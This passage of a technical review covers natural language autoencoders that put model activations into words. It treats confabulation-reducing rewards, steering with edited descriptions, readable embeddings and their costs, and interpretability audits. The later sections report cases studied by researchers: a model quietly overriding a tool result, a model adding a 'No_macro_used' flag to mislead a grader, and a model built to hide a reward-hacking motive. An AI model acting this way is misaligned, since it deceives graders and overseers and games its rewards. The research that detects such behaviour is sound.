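Lek and colleagues identify a kind of true information that may not raise the usual reward. Suppose activations are equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Without a description, guessing (1, 0) gives squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, for an average of 2. A true description that says the vector is horizontal leaves only (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the same guess gives an error of 0 or 4, which still averages 2. No other guess of length 1 does better. The description rules out half the possibilities but does not raise the reward, because the two remaining vectors have the same average, (0, 0), as all four.

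Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.6), the original could equally well have been (1, 0) or (0, 1), but a description of the vector as horizontal identifies it as (1, 0). With this reward, descriptions kept much of their gain in usefulness, while unsupported claims increased less and writing defects were fewer. But Flow-NLA still rewards predicting the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can also favour unsupported wording.

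### Rewarding accurate claims

A more direct remedy is to reward the verbalizer for accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing first tried penalizing false claims throughout training. This reduced the number of false claims, but mainly by making the descriptions vague. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly placed the event at Loyola Chicago. The verbalizer trained with the penalty mentioned a "likely university setting", which is correct but not very informative.

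They then added the factual reward only for the last 50 steps of training. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9. It checked the description's claims about the text against the text itself, and the predictions against several continuations written by the model. It was instructed to give almost no credit for vague statements. Accuracy improved substantially and vagueness increased only slightly. The main drawback was that the verbalizer became worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations.

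The simpler reward in *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* is the share of names and numbers in a description that also occur in the text. Over 800 further steps, that share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while variance explained stayed almost the same (0.413 and 0.419). This suggests that false names aren't necessary for reconstruction, at least at this fairly low level of accuracy. But the reward counts only exact matches, so a verbalizer can score well by repeating names from the text, whether or not the model was using them.

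Both rewards check only claims that can be compared with a text. In Bazzani and Mossing's scoring, claims about the model's inner state don't affect the score. Lek and colleagues warn that supervision from the text could also steer descriptions away from information found only in the activations, and that information is the main reason to use a verbalizer. Training a verbalizer to be accurate about the text might also make it more accurate about the model, but these experiments don't test that.

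Choosing the best of several descriptions is less effective. When Dingeto had a judge pick the most accurate of five, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%.

### Stopping earlier and reading for themes

Developers could also stop training after about 100 steps, before the decline that Bazzani and Mossing found in the verbalizers' ability to date books and identify mathematical methods. But the verbalizers kept getting better at finding secret words and inserted concepts for most of the 500 steps, so the best stopping point depends on what an auditor is looking for. Bazzani and Mossing recommend judging autoencoders on a wide range of tests.

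Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users of an existing autoencoder to look for themes in its output and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. They described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier positions.

This advice is sensible, but a verbalizer's own biases can also produce repetition. The verbalizers that kept writing "book" for models with other secret words would have looked consistent. Themes can also be wrong, as about a third were for Opus 4.6.

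Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld agree, but object that such methods may not exist for the behaviour that auditors most want to detect. An auditor can check a claim about a text by reading the text, but may have no record against which to check a suggestion that a model has a hidden goal. Šekrst and Geld propose that descriptions should list claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does, and come with the rate of false claims found in checkable cases. For an audit, they would accept a claim about what an activation does only if changing the activation changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

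## Whether descriptions predict and change behaviour

A description can predict what a model does without identifying the cause. If a verbalizer writes "rabbit" shortly before the model does, the model may have planned the word, or both may have produced it because it is likely after a line about a carrot. Intervening on the activation is a stronger test. If the activation contains a plan to write "rabbit", changing that part of it to "mouse" should make the model write "mouse" and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

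*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* illustrates this standard with a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", which suggested that Texas was an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had not used the Texas feature, replacing it should not have changed the answer.

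### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran two tests of this kind by editing descriptions. The first used the line of verse that ends with "grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 followed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers took the verbalizer's description z of the activation h at the line break and changed every word connected with the rhyme. "Rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor R then turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers used the difference to steer the model:

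Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z)

h′ = h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

Dividing Δ by its length keeps only its direction, and α sets the size of the push relative to the activation. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the reconstruction is (0.6, 0.5) before the edit and (0.6, 0.8) after it, then Δ is (0, 0.3). With α = 0.5, the push is (0, 2.5), so h′ is (3, 6.5). The researchers applied the push only at the line break, in the layer that the autoencoder describes.

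Taking the difference cancels any error that the two reconstructions share. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. But the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 when they used an autoencoder trained on the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

When α was 0.5 or more, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more in another layer or be spread over several tokens.

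"Mouse" also doesn't rhyme with "grab it", and a model with a new plan for the rhyme would presumably have chosen a word that does. The edit put "mouse" and "house" into the description, and the model then produced those words, so the vector may simply have made them more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and it makes their second test the better one.

### From "reward" to "penalty"

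In the second test, the system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The verbalizer's descriptions did mention that even numbers earned a reward.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the token at the end of the formula. They averaged the resulting differences and added the average to the activation at that token. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. Odd answers became much more common, and every answer was still a number.

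To get from "penalty" to an odd number, the model has to combine the changed information with the rule about even numbers, because the edit doesn't specify "odd" or any particular number. Just making the edited word more likely therefore can't explain the result.

A random vector served as a control, because any large push might disturb the preference for even numbers and make the model follow the request again. The edited descriptions produced odd answers more effectively than the random vector did. The control is especially important because the preference was fragile. Changing the size of the reward dramatically changed the share of even answers, and the behaviour didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

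The model gives odd numbers anyway when there is no reward, so the control doesn't rule out that the vector only cancelled the information about the reward, without adding a penalty. Asking the model for any whole number would distinguish the two explanations. It should give its usual mix of odd and even numbers if the vector only cancelled that information, and more odd numbers than usual if the vector added a penalty.

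### A changed belief or an added prompt

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second test as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the difference vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. On this reading, the result shows that the activation at that token affects the choice, but the activation could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. The weaker reading is plausible because a network can produce effective steering vectors from written descriptions alone, as HyperSteer does.

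Researchers could separate the two readings by making the same edit, changing "reward" to "penalty", in texts from different sources. The reconstructor would receive edited versions of the verbalizer's description, a hand-written text, and a description of an unrelated activation. If all the resulting vectors steered equally well, the effect would come from the edited words and wouldn't be evidence for the original description. If the vector from the verbalizer's description steered clearly better, that description would have contributed information about this particular activation. Researchers could also edit claims they know are false. If those edits steered as well as edits to true claims, successful steering would be poor evidence that a claim is true.

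Šekrst and Geld suggest a routine check in which an auditor edits one claim in a description of an activation and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour matches the claim. The check takes little effort and can find unsupported claims, but the weaker reading may still apply to a claim that passes.

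### Editing a model's doubts

Vitenko (2026) tested description edits on many more cases in *VERS*. The target was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers and often stops to check its work with words such as "Wait". The last paragraph of each description predicts the text that comes next. Vitenko replaced this paragraph with a prediction that the model would either continue its derivation or write "Wait, let me double-check that."

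Vitenko steered at two paragraph breaks in each of 200 correct solutions, once before an ordinary paragraph and once before a "Wait" paragraph, with α = 0.25. The table shows how often the next paragraph began by expressing doubt.

| Paragraph after the break in the original solution | No vector | Random vector of the same length | Continue edit | Doubt edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
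| "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |

Both edits had the intended effect where one was possible. But the measure of doubt counts words such as "Wait", which the doubt edit contains, so that result has the same weakness as the "mouse" example. The continue edit is better evidence because it reduced doubt without mentioning it.

Vitenko then averaged the continue edits from 35 points in one solution and added the resulting vector at paragraph breaks in other problems. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. A prompt asking for concise solutions reduced tokens by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy.

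Averaging the doubt edits in the same way did not measurably increase doubt. But reversing the continue vector nearly doubled the number of doubtful paragraphs at low strength. The wording of an edit therefore doesn't reliably predict its vector's effect. Vitenko notes that all 35 points came just before a doubt, so the activations may already have contained most of what the doubt edit was meant to add. Vitenko also says that hand-written texts might have worked without the verbalizer's descriptions, but didn't test this.

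### Predicting the effect of a change

Descriptions contain information about what a model will do next. Lek and colleagues gave a judge model only the description and asked it to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. With Anthropic's four released autoencoders, the judge was right 96.6–99.0% of the time. The judge could also predict fairly well whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, with average F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.84. But someone who had read the text might have made the same predictions.

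Predicting what the model would have done if the prompt had been different is harder, because it requires knowing what caused the behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with misleading hints. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct option, then one question with the square next to a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the hint and asked again. The hint had influenced Qwen if it now answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer.

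The test used 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 read a description of the activation at the last square, along with 48 labelled examples, and estimated the probability that the hint had influenced Qwen. Its scores improved over the autoencoder's first 100 training steps but not after that. Giving the verbalizer more layers and earlier positions didn't help either, although it improved scores on most of the other tests.

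Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do under other conditions. The choice of token may also be a problem, because at the square Qwen has not yet processed any options that come after it and may not have computed an answer. A later activation could be more informative.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues tested the same ability on behaviour they found in real conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that picks random numbers. It took the parameter "max" to be the highest possible result, though the code adds "min" to it. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

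The researchers collected 1,294 claims that a particular prompt edit would change a particular behaviour of Gemma. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. A predictor model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. The scores below are the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

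| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The descriptions often mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the link for only three.

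The descriptions could also mislead. Gemma once filled in the channel name "xqc" when a user asked about streaming goals, because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions suggested that Gemma was listing famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

These are strong results against using current descriptions to explain ordinary behaviour, but the study doesn't test edited descriptions. Its predictors could only read activations, because letting them steer the model or edit the prompt would have come close to running the experiment itself. The study also covers only causes that someone can remove by editing a prompt, which may exclude an unspoken suspicion of being tested.

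### Stories written for a brain area

Neuroscientists can test descriptions of brain areas by intervention too, by changing what a person reads rather than changing brain activity directly. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) began with fMRI recordings of three people listening to 20 hours of stories. They trained a model to predict each voxel's response from a language model's activations, then searched for the words and short phrases with the highest predicted responses. A language model summarized these as a description, such as "food preparation".

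A language model wrote new stories to test the descriptions, with each paragraph focused on the description of one voxel. The participants read the stories in the scanner. Of 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to the paragraph based on their description than to the others. The average increase was about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels.

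The failures don't seem to come from badly written stories, since the paragraphs matched their descriptions and the prediction models indicated they would work. The descriptions were more reliable when prediction models built from two different language models agreed about a voxel. Researchers can check this agreement before paying for another scan.

The researchers also tried to tell apart three regions that all respond to places by looking for descriptions that would activate one region more than the other two. "Location names" worked for the first region and "unappetizing foods" for the second, while "spatial positioning and directions" activated all three. Few neuroscientists would accept "unappetizing foods" as an account of what a place area does, so a description can pass this test without describing a region's main function.

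A description can also pass when it is too narrow. One voxel's description was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues think the voxel more likely responds to something general, such as social gatherings. A story about a birthday party would activate it either way, so the researchers would need a story about some other gathering to tell which description is right.

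## What readable embeddings cost and where they have been useful

Sun and colleagues describe their question-answering embeddings as comparable to many advanced opaque encoders. That is fair for SimCSE, an encoder from 2021, but less so for AnglE, the encoder that supplies the input to their own answer heads. Readable embeddings lose some accuracy, take the reader time and require extra computing, and how much depends on the method and the task.

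### Accuracy on similarity, search and clustering

The table gives average scores on seven similarity tests, six search collections and seven clustering tasks, all out of 100.

| Embedding | Coordinates | Similarity | Search | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 28,996 | 56.22 | 23.95 | 10.61 |
| QA-Emb-style questions | 10,654 | 65.20 | 17.19 | 29.02 |
| Contrastive questions (CQG-MBQA) | 9,614 | 77.60 | 29.97 | 35.48 |
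| Anchor texts (LDIR with AngIE) | 500 | 82.82 | 46.68 | 38.67 |
| AngIE itself | 1,024 | 85.93 | 56.19 | 42.11 |

The similarity score is Spearman's rank correlation, multiplied by 100. It compares the order in which people and the embedding rank pairs of sentences. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of pair i. With four pairs, an embedding that swaps the middle two has Σdᵢ² = 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Opitz and colleagues caution that the human ratings may mix similarity of meaning with relatedness, paraphrase and relevance, or may mostly reflect shared words. A high score therefore doesn't show which of these an embedding captures.

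The search score, nDCG@10, is based on only the first ten results and is higher when correct documents are nearer the top. If a query has one correct document, the score is 1/log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for third. The clustering score is highest when each cluster contains all of one category and nothing else.

Embeddings based on contrastive questions score about 10% lower than AngIE on similarity and nearly 50% lower on search. Those based on anchor texts score 4% lower on similarity and 17% lower on search. BM25, the standard keyword method, also has word weights that are easy to read, and it scores 43.23 on the same search collections, well above the contrastive questions. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and abstracts, even bag-of-words outperforms the contrastive questions, by 47.36 to 32.80. A likely reason is that the right abstract often depends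 on a particular gene or drug that no question mentions.

The second row understates what QA-Emb can do. Sun and colleagues adapted one of its six prompts to general articles and used trained heads to answer the questions. QA-Emb was designed to select questions for a particular prediction task, and it performed nearly as well as opaque embeddings when used that way in the brain-imaging study.

The contrastive questions and the anchor texts in the table both start from AngIE's embeddings, so the drop from the last row shows how much useful information is lost by making the embeddings readable. A developer could avoid the drop by searching with AngIE and showing users the readable vector as an explanation, but the explanation would then describe a different score from the one used to rank the documents. Anyone who needs the answers to determine the ranking, for example to justify a decision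 to a regulator, has to accept the lower accuracy.

### Newer encoders

AngIE is no longer among the best encoders. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared 26 encoders and ten language models on 37 tasks. The best encoder on similarity, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, averaged 88.8 on ten tests, including the seven above. The study used subsets of the test data, so Qwen3-Embedding-4B's lead of about three points over AngIE is only approximate. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) reports that the 8B version scored 88.58 on similarity and 69.44 on search, using another mix of tests.

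A newer encoder might improve a readable embedding, but it won't necessarily do so. Wang and colleagues also tried anchor texts with ModernBERT, which scores 85.07 on similarity by itself, almost as high as AngIE. The anchor version scored 79.49, more than three points below the anchor version built on AngIE.

A language model can also compare texts directly, without embeddings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best language model El Assadi and colleagues tested, scored 88.5 on similarity by reading each pair of texts and rating it. A user could also ask for its reasons, though these might not be what determined the rating. This method is practical for a few pairs but not for millions. One pass through the 37 tasks cost $154 with Gemini and $0.11 with an encoder that scored almost the same overall (77.2 against 77.6).

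### How much a person has to read

Sun and colleagues measure the reader's effort by what they call cognitive load, the number of questions answered yes for both texts:

cognitive load = Σ uᵢvᵢ

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the two texts' answers to question i, written as 1 or 0. In the earlier four-question example, the two sentences about a promise shared two yeses, so the load was 2. On the similarity tests, it is often far higher:

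| Embedding | Similarity | Average cognitive load |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 56.22 | 6 |
| QA-Emb-style questions | 65.20 | 1,467 |
| Contrastive questions, all 9,614 | 77.60 | 449 |
| Contrastive questions, 1,000 (estimated from a graph) | 75.24 | 43 |
| Anchor texts, 500, rounded to 1 or 0 | 75.87 | 14 |

To fully understand one similarity score from the contrastive questions, a person has to read about 449 questions. Limiting the embedding to 1,000 questions cuts this reading by nine-tenths but loses about two points of similarity.

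The anchor texts also lose accuracy to reach their low load of 14. To count shared yeses, Wang and colleagues set each text's highest values to 1 and the rest to 0, which lowered the similarity score from 82.82 to 75.87. They acknowledge that cognitive load doesn't apply to the more accurate version, where every anchor contributes to the score.

### General questions above specific ones

Oda and colleagues try to reduce the amount of reading without removing detail from the vector. They divide about 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into five, and repeat the split twice more. At every level, they generate contrastive questions, which go from general to specific as the clusters get smaller.

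| Level | Clusters | Questions | Similarity | Search | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 213 | 66.94 | 6.39 | 26.27 |
| 2 | 200 | 861 | 74.28 | 16.71 | 32.61 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,462 | 78.77 | 27.29 | 36.93 |
| 4 | 4,996 | 13,914 | 79.27 | 31.62 | 38.04 |

They consider the third level the best balance, because the fourth adds a lot of reading for little accuracy. This is true for similarity, which the fourth level improves by only half a point, but it improves search by 16%. On similarity, even the fourth level does no better than their rerun of the original contrastive method (79.28), so the benefit of the hierarchy is that it helps people read the vector.

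To link the levels, a language model rewrites each question as a statement. A second model then estimates how likely each specific statement is to entail each general statement from the cluster above, meaning that the general one must be true if the specific one is. For example, an article about a species of fly must also be about insects. The general question with the highest estimate becomes the specific question's parent.

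A reader can then look at the parents instead of the original questions. In one of Oda and colleagues' examples, the texts are a query about when blood pressure is too low and a passage that answers it. Four of the questions answered yes for both texts have only two parents between them, so the load for those questions falls from four to two. Accuracy is unaffected because the vector stays the same and only the reader's summary of it changes.

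The summary can also be wrong. One of the four questions asks whether the information relates to health or medical conditions, and its parent asks whether the article discusses physical or anatomical concepts. An article about the symptoms of depression could get a yes to the first and a no to the second. For many pairs of levels, over 67% of the specific questions entailed their parents, so up to a third may not have. The same model chose the parents and judged the entailment, so the true share of questions that entailed their parents may be lower.

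Oda and colleagues also varied the probability above which an answer counts as a yes. Scores peaked at a threshold of about 0.3, but the researchers warn that if the threshold is too low, the model may answer yes where a person would answer no. The best-scoring setting may therefore give less reliable answers. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, a short list of general questions scored better than the same number of randomly chosen specific questions, because most specific questions got a no for nearly every text.

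### Whether people understand the result

Cognitive load measures how much there is to read but not whether reading it helps. An embedding in which every answer is no would have a load of zero. The measure also doesn't account for whether the answers are correct, and it leaves out questions answered yes for only one of two texts, which a reader needs to see why the texts differ.

Sun and colleagues illustrate their embeddings with an example but don't test them on readers. Wang and colleagues and Oda and colleagues both say that more human evaluation is needed. The best evidence from people comes from Park and colleagues' experiments with annotators, but it concerns learned features rather than these embeddings. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes user studies of whether computed measures, such as how clear a concept's common theme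 is, agree with human perception.

Cognitive load needs a similar check. Researchers could show people three texts and ask which two the embedding rates as most similar. Some participants would also see all the questions answered yes for both texts in each pair, some would see only the parent questions among these, and some would see only the texts. If those who saw only the texts did as well as the others, the questions would not have helped people understand the embedding.

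### What the computing costs

The cost of question-answering embeddings depends mainly on which model answers the questions. Sun and colleagues estimate that using a language model to answer 10,000 questions about every passage in the MS MARCO collection would cost $244,551, or nearly three cents per passage for 500 prompts. At the same prices, a list of 35 questions, like the one in the later brain study, would need only two prompts per passage and cost about $1,000 for the whole collection. With a list that short, a language model can answer every question directly, which avoids the errors of trained heads.

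About $10 of the $41 total with trained heads pays for computing, which consists of 36 hours of training and 90 hours of embedding on an old graphics card that rents for eight cents an hour. Anchor texts cost even less to set up because they need no language model. Once someone has chosen and embedded the anchors, each new text takes one pass through the encoder and a few hundred cosine calculations.

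A sparse autoencoder needs training and labels, but labels have become cheap, and applying the autoencoder takes little more than a matrix multiplication.

Natural language autoencoders cost much more to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the joint training for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 chips each, or 576 chip-hours. At the $2.49 an hour that El Assadi and colleagues assume for an H100, this is about $1,400, not counting the warm start. The larger problem is the length of the descriptions, which run to about 500 tokens per activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens, far more than an auditor could read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to describe in full, and rule out describing every token while a model is in training. Sparse autoencoders or linear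 probes might take little enough compute to run on every token during training.

### Tracing a fault to its training data

Auditors may accept these drawbacks because they study a few puzzling transcripts instead of millions of documents. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders this way to investigate the language switching mentioned earlier, before it released Claude Opus 4.6.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which the model switched from English to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the answer began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer wasn't naming languages at random. In the Russian case, the user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared.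 The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They later found such examples in the data.

This is the best evidence so far that descriptions are useful, because the training data independently confirmed the suspicion. It doesn't show that the descriptions were necessary, because an engineer who saw a model answer English prompts in Russian might have searched the data for such examples anyway. But the descriptions did point to a specific kind of fault to search for.

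### A tool result that the model ignored

In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. The researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

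Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. This conclusion is less secure, because the graph doesn't test for an intention to deceive, and descriptions leave out so much that not finding deception in the earlier ones is weak evidence.

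In a third case, from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told to complete a task without macros but used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". According to the descriptions, the variable was a way to mislead whoever graded the task. A careful reader of the code could have suspected the same, although the model's written output didn't explain the variable.

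### Finding a hidden motive

To measure usefulness more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent a model with a known hidden motive. This was the altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5 described earlier, which secretly exploits biases in reward models. The fictional Oxford study in its training data listed 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them.

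The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the condition, it could talk to the target, search the training data, and use a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. It succeeded if its report established that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models, and finding the chocolate behavior alone wasn't enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned on 22 reports they graded by hand.

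Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor won 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It revealed features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Earlier auditors had succeeded with sparse autoencoders trained on data that included the fictional study. Neither kind of autoencoder in this test had been trained on that study, which makes the test more like an audit where nobody knows what to look for. But only the natural language autoencoder started from a copy of the altered model, which gave it an advantage.

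A success rate of 12–15% is still low. If each audit independently had a 13% chance of finding the motive, ten audits would find it at least once about 75% of the time, compared with at most 26% if the chance were 3%. An auditor of a real model would then have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

Natural language autoencoders also helped when the auditor could search all the training data. They gave no benefit when it could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fictional study, because the auditor found the documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". The autoencoders mainly helped the auditor connect habits it had already seen to the motive behind them, and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits it found.

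The result also depended on the layer. The researchers chose one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through, the depth used in their main tests, often mentioned the individual biases but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose and would have to train autoencoders at several.
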